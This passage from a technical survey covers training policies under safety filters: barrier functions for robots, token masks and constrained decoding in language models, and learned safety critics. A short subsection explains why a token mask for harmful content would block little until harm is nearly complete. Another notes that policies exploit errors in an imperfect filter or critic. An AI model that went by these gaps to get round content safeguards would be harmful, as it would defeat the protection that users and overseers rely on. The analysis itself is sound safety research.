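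*HULK* applies the method to a G1 that carries heavy loads. Its barrier function is positive while the capture point is close enough to the feet. The capture point is the spot on the ground where the robot would need support to stop. The ablation ran two policies in simulation without a filter, one trained with the barrier and one trained without it.

| Measure | Trained without barrier | Trained with barrier |
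|---|---|---|
| Forward speed error, 10 kg per arm | 0.242 m/s | 0.210 m/s |
| Sideways speed error, 10 kg per arm | 0.257 m/s | 0.142 m/s |
| Worst capture-point margin after a push | −0.251 m | −0.162 m |
| Largest push survived in every direction | 110 N | 130 N |
| Speed and turning error, 20 N on each wrist | 0.543 | 0.752 |
| Speed and turning error, 40 N on each wrist | 0.839 | 0.948 |

Training with the barrier improved the robot's balance and its walking with a load, but the robot followed commands less accurately when forces pulled at its wrists. A negative margin means that the capture point left the area around the feet. The barrier allows some of this for recovery steps, so a negative margin is not necessarily a violation. The uncertainties in the paper come from repeated tests of one policy per variant, so they don't include variation between training runs. No one tested the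 robot with the filter still running, so the results show a benefit from training with the barrier but not how much protection the robot lost when the filter was removed.

The filter influenced the policy on the real robot less directly, because that policy learned by imitating two teacher policies, only one of which had trained with the barrier. It did well in the hardware tests, for example completing five of six trials with a 150 kg cart, but it was not compared on hardware with a version trained without the barrier.

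### Keeping the filter and preparing the policy for it

A policy can only internalise constraints that exist during training. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) addresses robots that must avoid obstacles unknown when the policy was trained. Its policies are trackers, networks that make a humanoid follow a given motion, and a CBF filter corrects the joint torques. The method keeps the filter and adapts the tracker to it.

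They describe three problems with adding a filter to a tracker that was trained without one. First, the filter's corrections disturb the robot's balance in ways the tracker did not encounter in training. In one simulation, a correction at the torso led to a sharp forward bend and a raised knee, and the hand then met another obstacle while the robot was still recovering. Second, the tracker keeps following a reference that passes through the obstacle, so its actions repeatedly conflict with the filter's corrections. Third, the tracker has no information about where the obstacle is, so it must propose the same action whether a ball lies just left or just right of the hand's path, although the two cases call for opposite movements.

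CoFiT continues training the tracker with the filter on. The tracker receives the barrier value of the nearest constraint, how fast that value is changing, and which actions the constraint permits. It also receives a short history of these values and of the filter's corrections. Training penalizes proposed actions that violate a constraint, as well as large corrections and use of the filter's slack variable. The table shows the share of time spent in violation in simulated household scenes, with the filter on in every test. TWIST2 and SONIC are existing trackers.

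| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| CoFiT | 1.7% | 11.3% |

Violations occur despite the filter because it has a slack variable, relies on an imperfect model and updates only at intervals. For TWIST2, training with the filter alone brought little improvement. Giving the tracker information about the constraint helped far more than penalties, because a penalty cannot teach it to avoid an obstacle it cannot detect. For SONIC, the gains were smaller, and training with the filter raised the average position error from 7.1 to 12.6 cm, or to 13.1 cm with CoFiT.

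On a real G1 that had to reach past a basketball, the TWIST2 tracker trained without the filter thrashed so violently with the filter on that the operator had to stop five of ten trials. When it was trained with CoFiT, it completed all ten, and the time in violation fell from 47% to 8%. SONIC completed all ten trials with either kind of training. For TWIST2, adding a filter to a policy trained without one was itself a hazard. Mohnot and colleagues did not test their trackers with the filter off, but that test would have had little meaning for a system that must deal with new obstacles.

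### When reliance appears

In these experiments, a missing or weak correction penalty was the most consistent warning sign that a policy would perform poorly without the filter. The drone policies with penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 and the point robot trained with the filter alone performed excellently with the filter and poorly without it. A non-zero penalty is therefore not by itself evidence that the policy has internalised the constraint.

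The risk is greater when the task reward favours actions at or beyond the safety limit, because the filter removes the consequences of choosing them. For example, the drone's reference left the permitted box, and the risk-taking Snake agent could win by cutting off its opponent. If the best behaviour is well inside the safe set, the policy may become safe without any penalty.

A policy also relies more on the filter when it has no experience of uncorrected mistakes, because it has not learned which actions cause violations or how to recover from states the filter would have prevented. A correction penalty can teach it to avoid those actions, but gives it no practice in recovering from those states. This may be why heavily penalised drone policies still broke constraints, and why Snake agents penalised for blocked actions still performed worse than the unshielded agent. Training partly without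 the filter gives the policy experience of both violations and recovery, if the reward reflects violations and the designer can tolerate them.

The work on humanoids adds the condition that the policy must receive the information the filter uses. Otherwise, the policy cannot reproduce the filter's decisions. For example, a robot that cannot sense a wall can only become safe by driving slowly everywhere.

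### The missing test for differentiable filters

None of the experiments in this section passes a gradient through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues trained policies with and without that gradient, but they counted interventions in runs with the filter on. No experiment covered here trains policies both ways, with the same filter and tasks, and then compares them with the filter off.

A2C with a state-value critic makes the same updates in both setups, so its results with the filter off must also be the same. This should hold for PPO too if it scores the stored proposals. The weakly penalised drone policies would therefore probably also have collapsed if PPO had trained them with a differentiable filter.

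For algorithms that differentiate a critic or a simulator, either differentiating through the filter or treating it as part of the environment could work better once the filter is removed. Without a penalty, the gradient through the filter cannot bring an unsafe proposal back or push it further out, whereas an inaccurate critic of proposals might push it further out. With a penalty, treating the filter as part of the environment led to fewer interventions on the quadrotor, but the policy may not do better without the filter, because many tiny corrections may matter less than a few large ones.

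A useful experiment would train TD3 in both setups from the same initial parameters, choose penalty weights that give similar returns with the filter on, and then remove the filter. It should also include a policy trained with the penalty but without executing the filter's corrections. In *CBF-RL*, that variant showed that little of the internalisation came from the filter itself.

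## Masks and constrained decoding in language models

Most filters in the previous sections correct a vector of numbers, such as a velocity or a torque. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed list. A filter can therefore remove forbidden tokens before the model chooses, as the preemptive shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does with actions. Developers mainly use such filters to guarantee valid syntax, for example when another program must read the output as JSON (a common data format) or run it as a database query.

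### How a token mask works

At every step the model gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. In constrained decoding, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes it, a parser reads the output so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

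$$\tilde p(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if token } v \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{allowed } v} p(v)$$

Here $Z$ is the probability that the model would have chosen an allowed token without the mask.

Suppose three tokens have the logits $(2, 1, 0)$ and therefore the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the grammar forbids the first token, the allowed tokens have total probability $Z = 0.335$, and the mask raises their probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269 without changing their ratio. The result is the model's distribution conditioned on the token being allowed.

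A filter that replaces a forbidden token after the draw gives a different result. If it always replaced the first token with the second, the second would have a probability of 0.910 and the third would stay at 0.090. This corresponds to projection, which sends each unsafe proposal to one particular safe action. Tokens have no natural distance between them, so the designer would have to decide which allowed token counts as closest.

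The mask is still a projection, but it projects the model's probabilities rather than a single action, as a CBF-QP does. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) show that of all distributions over the allowed tokens, the masked one is closest to the original as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. For the mask, this divergence equals $\log(1/Z)$, which is 1.09 in the example, while the replacement filter would give 1.20.

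### The gradient with and without the mask

Suppose the model samples the second token and the update weights its log-probability by an advantage. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to the three logits depends on whether the calculation includes the mask:

| Log-probability | Gradient with respect to the logits |
|---|---|
| Through the mask, $\log \tilde p$ | $(0,\ 0.269,\ -0.269)$ |
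| Without the mask, $\log p$ | $(-0.665,\ 0.755,\ -0.090)$ |

A forbidden action's logit gets no gradient through the mask, because every value of that logit leads to the same masked distribution. This is action aliasing again, in the logits. Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the gradient through the mask is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

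The earlier rule of scoring the proposed action in log-probability updates does not apply here because the mask acts before sampling. There is therefore no separate proposal, and the sampled token has an ordinary probability under the masked distribution.

If the update computes log-probabilities without the mask, it uses a different distribution from the one the model sampled from. A positive advantage then lowers the forbidden token's logit and a negative one raises it, even though the model never sampled that token. Since $\log p = \log \tilde p + \log Z$ for every allowed token, the unmasked and masked gradients differ by the gradient of $\log Z$, which in this example is $(-0.665,\ 0.486,\ 0.179)$ whichever allowed token the model samples.

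This extra term averages to zero if the advantages do. Suppose the second token gets a reward of 1 and the third gets 0. The masked policy's average reward is 0.731, so the advantages are 0.269 and $-0.731$. The extra term pushes the forbidden logit down by 0.179 in 73.1% of samples and up by 0.486 in the other 26.9%, which averages to zero. So with an accurate critic, ignoring the mask only adds noise to the first update on a batch of data.

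Leaving the mask out of the calculation is more of a problem in later updates on the same batch, because the ratio of new to old probabilities that PPO limits then also contains the change in $Z$. PPO may therefore treat the policy as having changed a lot when only the probability of forbidden actions has changed.

### Invalid actions in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested these variants in a small real-time strategy game where an agent sends workers to harvest resources. At each step, the agent must pick a square containing a unit it can command. Usually only two squares qualify, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. A mask restricted the choice of unit and of attack target. They trained each variant with PPO four times for 500,000 steps.

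The table gives the final average return. For the "Penalty" column, the policy was trained without a mask and received a fixed penalty for each invalid action. The column shows the best result from four penalty sizes, including zero.

| Map | Penalty | Mask | Mask ignored in the gradient | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
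| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The penalty worked only on the smallest map. On the larger ones, the agent rarely found a valid action that earned a reward, so it learned to avoid penalties without learning the task. The drone and robot experiments avoided this problem because when the filter rejected an action, it carried out a useful one instead.

Ignoring the mask in the gradient did not prevent learning, as the averaging argument suggests. On the smallest map, this variant learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources. But its policy changed far more between updates, as measured by KL divergence. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training steps to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% when the gradient included the mask.

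The last column reports a filter-off test. The policies relied on the mask, and relied on it more on larger maps. On the 16×16 map, about 166 of the 200 actions in an episode selected an invalid unit. Huang and Ontañón still describe the behaviour as useful, with some justification, since the other 17% or so selected a valid unit, compared with less than 1% for random choice.

Some of this can happen without any gradient on the forbidden logits. In the three-token example, training that favours the second token raises its logit and lowers the third by the same amount. Once the logits reach $(2, 4, -3)$, the forbidden token's unmasked probability has fallen from 66.5% to 12%, although its logit has not changed. A policy that becomes confident in a valid action makes invalid ones less likely as a side effect. This does not happen in states where several valid actions are about equally good.

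Huang and Ontañón did not test the policies whose gradients were computed without the mask to see how they behaved once it was removed from sampling too. That test would have shown whether the noisier update at least trains the policy to avoid invalid actions.

### Constrained training and constrained decoding

Supervised learning offers a cleaner comparison because the model copies example outputs and does not explore. *Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (Papay, Klinger and Padó, 2021) studies conditional random fields (CRFs), an older type of model that labels the words of a sentence. A linear-chain CRF scores each label and each pair of neighbouring labels, so it cannot by itself represent a rule about labels that are further apart. The paper adds such rules by conditioning the model on the set of valid label sequences.

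In constrained decoding, the model was trained without the rules, which were added afterwards, like a deployment-only filter. In constrained training, the rules were part of the model throughout training, and the gradient passed through the conditioning.

Constrained training provably never fits the data worse than constrained decoding. Constrained training looks for the parameters that give the valid examples the highest probability under the rules. The parameters found by unconstrained training, which constrained decoding uses, are among the candidates, so the best candidate is at least as good.

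A small example shows how the two can differ. In the data, 40% of sequences are *acd*, 30% are *bcd* and 30% are *bce*. The rules forbid *ace*. Because *c* is always in the middle, an unconstrained CRF has to treat the first and last letters as independent. It learns that *a* comes first 40% of the time and *d* comes last 70% of the time, and multiplies these probabilities.

| Sequence | Data | Trained without rules | Rules added at decoding | Rules in training |
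|---|---|---|---|---|
| *acd* | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| *bcd* | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| *bce* | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| *ace* (forbidden) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Applying the rules at decoding removes the forbidden sequence but leaves *bcd* as the most likely output, when it should be *acd*. Constrained training matches the data almost exactly.

The model trained with the rules fits the data better but relies more on the rules. In this kind of model, the weight of *ace* times the weight of *bcd* always equals the weight of *acd* times the weight of *bce*, so a model that fits the data under the rules has to give *ace* as much weight as *acd*. Without the rules, *ace* would make up about 29% of that model's outputs among these four sequences, compared with 12% for the model trained without them. The constraint lets training adjust the weight of forbidden outputs freely to improve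 the fit. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) similarly concludes, from a theoretical comparison, that constraints applied at inference can favour models that violate them more, while a penalty in training discourages violations.

On real data the differences were smaller. The task was semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom in a sentence. One rule, for example, was that each main role may occur only once per event. All models were built on the same pretrained language model. The F1 score, which combines the share of marked roles that are correct with the share of correct roles that the model finds, averaged 86.63 over five runs without rules, 87.20 with rules at decoding and 87.51 with rules in training. The gain from decoding to training is statistically significant. Any gain is notable because only 0.84% of the unconstrained model's outputs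 broke the rules.

The theorem concerns how well a model can fit the data distribution, not how many examples it needs. *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output* (Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues, 2005) compared two methods. One trained separate classifiers and combined them under constraints afterwards, and the other included the constraints in training. Including them in training was better when the individual classifiers were hard to learn, but the difference could take many examples to appear. With little data, or when the model is nearly right without the constraint, adding the constraint at decoding may work just as well.

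### Valid tokens and valid outputs

Papay and colleagues could condition on whole valid sequences because a CRF's short memory allows the probabilities of all those sequences to be summed exactly. A modern language model takes the entire preceding text into account, so this sum is infeasible to compute. The usual mask instead conditions each token separately, which produces a different distribution over complete outputs.

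*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of five binary digits to illustrate how masking tokens differs from conditioning on validity. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If the model gives all 32 possible strings equal probability, conditioning on validity gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. A token mask allows both digits at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half of the time, and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

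The mask makes sure that a valid completion exists but ignores how likely the model is to produce one. Let $c(y)$ be the probability that the model, continuing without a mask from the partial output $y$, ends with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for conditioning on a valid whole output:

$$p(v \mid y,\ \text{valid}) = p(v \mid y)\,\frac{c(yv)}{c(y)}$$

where $yv$ is the partial output with token $v$ added. At the first digit, $c(0) = 1/16$, $c(1) = 1$ and $c$ of the empty string is 17/32. The rule gives the digit 0 a probability of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \div \tfrac{17}{32} = 1/17$, as it should.

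Methods that aim for this distribution are called grammar-aligned decoding. The best-known algorithm, ASAp, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples repeatedly and lowers the probability of beginnings that led to invalid outputs. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate $c$ in advance. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unmasked outputs from the language model and record which ones are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. At each step, the decoder adds the logarithm of the estimate to the logits of the allowed tokens.

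On grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, the versions that used the parser's state had four to five times less KL divergence from the correct distribution than plain masking. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. ASAp's divergence was on average about ten times that of the parser-state versions, and therefore also larger than plain masking's. ASAp does approach the correct distribution if it can sample long enough.

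This distortion is mainly a problem for masks added after training. A model that trains through a token mask can learn to start with 0 only one time in 17, because it can still shift probability between allowed tokens. In reinforcement learning, the goal is usually not to match the original model's distribution, and beginnings that lead to good outputs get higher returns.

### Effects on the quality of answers

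Reddy and colleagues measured how much a mask added after training reduces accuracy. They gave six language models competition mathematics problems from MATH500 and required the answer as a JSON object. To separate the effect of the mask from that of the instructions, they also tested the models with a plain prompt and with a prompt that described the format but did not enforce it. The last column shows their remedy, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the JSON object with the draft in its context. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

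| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Format described | Format described and enforced | Draft first, then enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

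Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5 points, while enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to small values of $Z$. The total KL divergence is the expected sum of $\log(1/Z)$ over the output's tokens, so it grows at every step where the model would most likely have produced a forbidden token. For example, a model that would normally begin with "The answer" gives an opening brace very little probability, but the mask forces it to start with the brace and continue from text it would rarely have written.

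Part of the loss has a simpler explanation. Their example format has room only for a final answer, so the mask also stops the model from working through the problem first. Asked to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$, the masked model answered 27, the intermediate value of $2x-1$, instead of 14. The draft restores the room for reasoning and also makes the format more likely, so its success does not show which matters more. Testing a format with a field for the working would separate the two effects.

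The same mask helps most when models rarely produce valid output on their own. The FOLIO and GSM8K scores here count an answer only if it is both correct and in the right format. On FOLIO, which requires translating sentences into formal logic, the models scored between 0 and 1% with instructions alone and between 15 and 23% with the mask. On the easier GSM8K arithmetic problems, the mask raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 76.8 to 80.9% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's from 91.1 to 86.4%. A more capable model may therefore lose more than it gains from a mask. For program code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also found that constraints helped a small model more than a large one, as long as the constraints matched the intended code.

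All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the losses may not carry over to the strongest current models. The effect of forced text is more general. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that JSON field names influence the values because they come first. Two formats that mean the same to the receiving program can therefore lead to different answers.

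### Masks in reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a mask that excludes tokens because they are improbable rather than because they break a rule. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of about $p$, and top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable. Both avoid sampling very unlikely tokens, which could otherwise become learning targets.

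*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the problem this causes. Its training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is similar to PPO but computes advantages by comparing several answers to the same question. It also uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With the logits $(2, 1, 0)$ and $p = 0.9$, top-p sampling removes the third token and draws the second with a probability of 0.269. If the training program computes the second token's probability from all three logits, it gets 0.245, so the ratio is 0.91 before the model has changed.

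DeepSeek stores the mask used for each sampled token and applies it again when computing the new probability, so its ratio to the old one starts at 1. The gradient passes through the rescaling, but the stored mask is a constant, like a constraint behind a stop-gradient. DeepSeek reports that this combination preserved language consistency during training, but gives no figures for the comparison.

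A sampling mask depends on the model's own probabilities, so a token it removes at one point in training may become available again later. A grammar's rules stay fixed during training, so if the gradient passes through the mask, a token they forbid never gets a direct training signal.

In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) do the opposite for a grammar, sampling outputs through the mask but computing the rewards and the update from unmasked probabilities, as in the variant that Huang and Ontañón call naive. They do this because rescaling hides how unlikely a valid output is. With the logits $(10, 1, 0)$ and the first token forbidden, the second token has a probability of 0.731 with the mask but only about 0.0001 without it. Their update does not use a ratio of new to old probabilities, so it avoids the problem that DeepSeek describes.

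The method needs no correct answers. For each input, the model generates three outputs by sampling and one by beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. A frozen copy of the model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be recovered from it. Each output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others.

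These four advantages always add up to zero, so the extra gradient from ignoring the mask cancels exactly at the first token, where all candidates share the same $Z$. Once the candidates diverge, this gradient raises the probability of allowed tokens along the better ones and lowers it along the worse ones. This can teach the model to prefer good valid outputs, but nothing trains it to avoid invalid outputs in general. The loss term meant to keep the model close to its original version, as printed, lowers the unmasked probability of every candidate. This would average out with unmasked sampling, but here it tends to shift probability towards forbidden tokens.

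The table shows scores for the smallest and largest models, all with the mask on. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable allowed token.

| Task | Model size | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into sign-language glosses | 1 billion | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| | 8 billion | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Classifying scientific abstracts | 1 billion | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
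| | 8 billion | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Finding names in text | 1 billion | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| | 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

Training under the mask improved every greedy result, and on the first two tasks it also beat beam search, which takes about three times as much computation for each output. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the figures do not show how much results vary between training runs. They also did not train a version that scores outputs through the mask, so we cannot tell whether their choice was better than DeepSeek's.

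They also tested whether correcting the distortion from token masks improves answers. With the smallest model, they sampled ten outputs per input and chose among them, with and without weights that correct for local masking. The correction lowered the translation score from 0.346 to 0.302 but raised the scores on the other two tasks by 0.012 and 0.023. A distribution closer to the model's own therefore does not always produce better answers, particularly if the model gives high probability to poor answers.

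Training with a particular grammar also means that a new grammar requires a new training run, while a mask added at decoding can change with every request.

### Validity with the mask removed

With a correct grammar mask, every finished output is valid. Without one, how often outputs are valid depends heavily on the model and the format. Papay and colleagues' CRFs broke their rules in less than 1% of outputs, while Huang and Ontañón's game agents made invalid choices on most steps when tested without their mask.

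None of the studies here runs the most important experiment for language models, which is to train a model with a grammar mask, once with and once without the mask in the gradient, and then measure how often its unmasked outputs are valid. Tuccio and colleagues evaluate their trained models only with the grammar enforced. The mathematics suggests that neither version would reliably learn the grammar. A developer who needs valid output without a mask can reward validity directly. Tuccio and colleagues describe earlier work that does this with a program that checks JSON outputs, but they warn that the signal is weak when most samples are invalid.

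### From syntax to harmful content

Some of these results hold for any rule about tokens, including one meant to prevent harmful text. A masked token gets no gradient through the mask, and a model trained under the mask may come to depend on it. The guarantee of valid output does not extend to harmless output, because it relies on a parser that checks validity without error, and no such test exists for harm. The same sentence about a poison may be harmless in a novel and dangerous in reply to a particular question, and the same instructions can be worded in countless ways.

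A grammar mask allows a token if some valid completion still exists. A safety mask built on the same rule would not be useful, even with a perfect judge of finished texts. Almost any unfinished text has a harmless completion, since the next words could always be a refusal to continue, so the mask would block almost nothing until the harmful part was nearly complete.

The rule for conditioning on whole outputs is a better model for this case. If $c(y)$ is the probability that the finished text will be harmless, the rule lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to harm, well before the harm is explicit. Özgü and colleagues show that a small model can estimate the corresponding probability for a grammar, that the finished text will be valid. But they had two things that a filter for harmful content would lack: error-free training labels from a parser, and an ordinary mask that guaranteed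 validity even where the estimate was wrong.

The choice of what a mask allows can also introduce new errors. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested a mask that restricted a model's choice to the names of available tools. In one test, the mask raised the share of correct tool choices from 49.5% to 78.1% by eliminating formatting errors. In another, which included requests that no tool could handle, a different model's reliability fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the mask led it to name a tool anyway. Every masked output was formally valid. A mask on content would need to let the model decline, or it could force a wrong answer where the unmasked model would have given none.

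## When the filter is inaccurate, learned or trainable

Most of the results so far assume that the filter's safe action set is correct and fixed during training. Real filters rely on approximate models of the machine. Newer ones are neural networks that learn from data, and some learn together with the policy. A policy trained with such a filter adapts to what the filter permits, which may differ from what is safe.

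### Errors in the filter's model

A small test in *FAITH* measures the effect. A robot on a line controls its acceleration, up to 1 in either direction, and must stay within a distance of 1 of the centre. The reward is highest at a distance of 2, so the robot always has an incentive to cross the safety boundary. *FAITH* uses PPO to train policies inside an exact CBF filter and inside two simplified ones, which ignore the acceleration limit and assume the robot can change its velocity instantly. The results appear to cover only starting states from which the robot can stay safe.

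| Filter in training and testing | Return | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
| Simplified, gain 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, gain 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

The policies inherited their filters' errors, whether the filter was too permissive or too cautious. If the speed limit is the gain times the distance to the boundary, as at the wall, a gain of 3 permits a speed of 1.5 at a distance of 0.5. With a maximum deceleration of 1, the robot needs a distance of 1.125 to stop from that speed, so it can't stop before the boundary. A gain of 0.5 permits a speed of only 0.25 at the same distance, which is safe but slow.

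The permissive filter has the highest return in the training log, but that return exceeds −219.4, the exact return of the best safe controller here. A return above the safe maximum is a warning sign whenever the designer can estimate that maximum. The filter's own condition may hold on every step, so only violations of the real limit reveal the problem. With an over-cautious filter, the return levels off early and the filter often corrects actions in states far from the limit.

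A poor model can also leave the filter's quadratic program without a solution. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, found that their CBF-QP often had no solution near the safety boundary. On a simulated four-legged robot, SAC with this filter had about 17,500 violations during training, compared with about 1,900 for SAC without a filter. They note that more tuning might have helped. Kushwaha and Biron report the slack rate alongside the intervention rate, so readers can see such failures.

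It is also useful to record the filter's predicted safety scores alongside the scores of the states actually reached. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tested a filter that used a simulator's standard physics to predict a walking robot's next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted score once fell to about 0.5 while the actual score stayed near 1, and the filter made needless corrections. The sign of the difference between the two scores shows whether the filter is too cautious or too permissive.

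### Replacing the filter

Suppose a policy trains at the wall with a filter gain of 1, and the designer later raises the gain to 5. At $x_1 = 0.8$, the limit rises from 0.2 to 1.0. A policy that always proposes 1.0 speeds up at once, while one that learned to propose 0.2 stays at the old limit. If the gain instead drops from 5 to 1, the filter corrects proposals it used to allow.

Replacing the filter also makes the critic out of date. If the critic evaluates proposed actions, its value estimates include the effect of the old filter's corrections. If it evaluates executed actions, it still predicts later rewards under the old filter. The replacement should appear in the log as a jump in the critic's loss and a step change in the intervention rate.

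*Turning Safety into Competence* calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and deployment. *FAITH* gives evidence that a filter can be reused to train a new policy. On a simulated driving task, a policy trained from scratch inside a finished, frozen filter had no violations and a return of 18.5, compared with 19.2 for the policy that had trained alongside the filter. *FAITH* did not test an old policy under a new filter.

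### Errors in a learned safety critic

For many robots, nobody can write down a barrier function. The filter can instead use a safety critic, a network that learns from data how dangerous a state or action is, and accept an action if the predicted danger is low enough.

Suppose the critic wrongly accepts one unsafe action in a thousand. This hardly matters for actions chosen at random. But if a wrongly accepted action yields a higher return than any safe one, the best policy under the filter chooses it every time. A low error rate on test data is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter will perform with a policy trained to maximise return.

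The filter is also likely to make errors on the actions the task policy tends to propose. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that safety critics usually train on the actions of a cautious safety policy. If that safety policy never touches a bag, the critic has hardly any data on dragging one across a table, yet the filter has to judge that action when the task policy proposes it.

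Other filters train inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a compressed representation of the camera images. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model trained without data on the robot entering a failure region predicted that the robot would jump from there to a safe place. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that such overly optimistic predictions delay interventions when the robot needs them.

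The quality of a learned filter can vary widely between training runs. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports no mistakes in three runs with one learned safety policy and more than 25 with another. On a cart-pole task, every mistake happened while the safety policy was already in control, so the switch to it had come too late. The log should record whether the filter was intervening when a violation occurred. If it was, it probably corrected too late or poorly, whereas a violation with no preceding intervention suggests that the filter wrongly accepted an action.

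### A learned filter trained without the reward's gradient

The safety critic in *FAITH*, $Q(x,u)$, predicts the worst harm still to come if the robot takes action $u$ and then acts as safely as possible. A value of zero or less means no violation. A second network is the filter, and learns to output the executed action $\tilde u$ by minimising

$$\lVert \tilde u - u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ Q(x,\tilde u)+\delta\big)$$

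The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises actions whose predicted harm exceeds the margin $-\delta$. If no action is acceptable, a large $\lambda$ makes the filter choose one with low predicted harm.

PPO trains the policy on the task reward alone. The filter is part of the environment and stays frozen during each policy update. Although the filter is a differentiable network, the reward's gradient does not pass through it or change it.

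On the line task, the policy committed no violations when it started from the recoverable states, and its return was within 1% of the best safe return. A simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk near protected regions that represented people. It stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 trajectories and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in 80.4% of trajectories. When strong pushes made some violations hard to avoid, the humanoid was safe in 85.5% of trajectories, compared with 84.5% for the best simplified CBF filter, a difference within sampling error.

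During training, a cautious backup policy sometimes takes over so that the critic also learns from its actions. Without this data, the average safety rate on the line task fell to 84% and varied widely between runs, while the return hardly changed. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at a quarter of its normal value, almost every run on the line task violated the limit, and the return again rose above the safe maximum.

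One comparison suggests that optimising harder against a learned critic can reduce safety. When the experimenters replaced the filter network with a search that sampled 1,025 actions and took the accepted one closest to the proposal, the safety rate on the driving task fell from 100% to 96.9%. A precise search may exploit small errors in the critic that a trained network smooths over, but the evidence is weak because it comes from three training runs.

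### A learned filter with a gradient

Ju and colleagues let a gradient pass through a learned filter. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will avoid falling for a fixed number of steps. The filter uses the more pessimistic predictions from five copies of the critic. Recorded failures make up 80% of each training batch so that the critic can still predict falls as they become rare.

Let $q_s(x,u)$ be the predicted safety score, $k$ the score the filter requires, and $a = \nabla_u q_s(x,u)$ the direction in which the score rises fastest. The executed action is

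$$\tilde u = u + \frac{\max\big(0,\ k - q_s(x,u)\big)}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; a$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the five predictions disagree. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, but with $\lambda_s = 1{,}000$ this matters only where the score hardly responds to the action.

PPO trains the policy, so the filter's derivative affects training only through an added loss on the distance between the policy's mean action and the filter's output. Without noise and slack, the correction has length $(k-q_s)/\lVert a\rVert$. The policy can shorten it by raising the score or by moving to actions where the score is steeper. If the score is wrong, either change may not make the robot safer.

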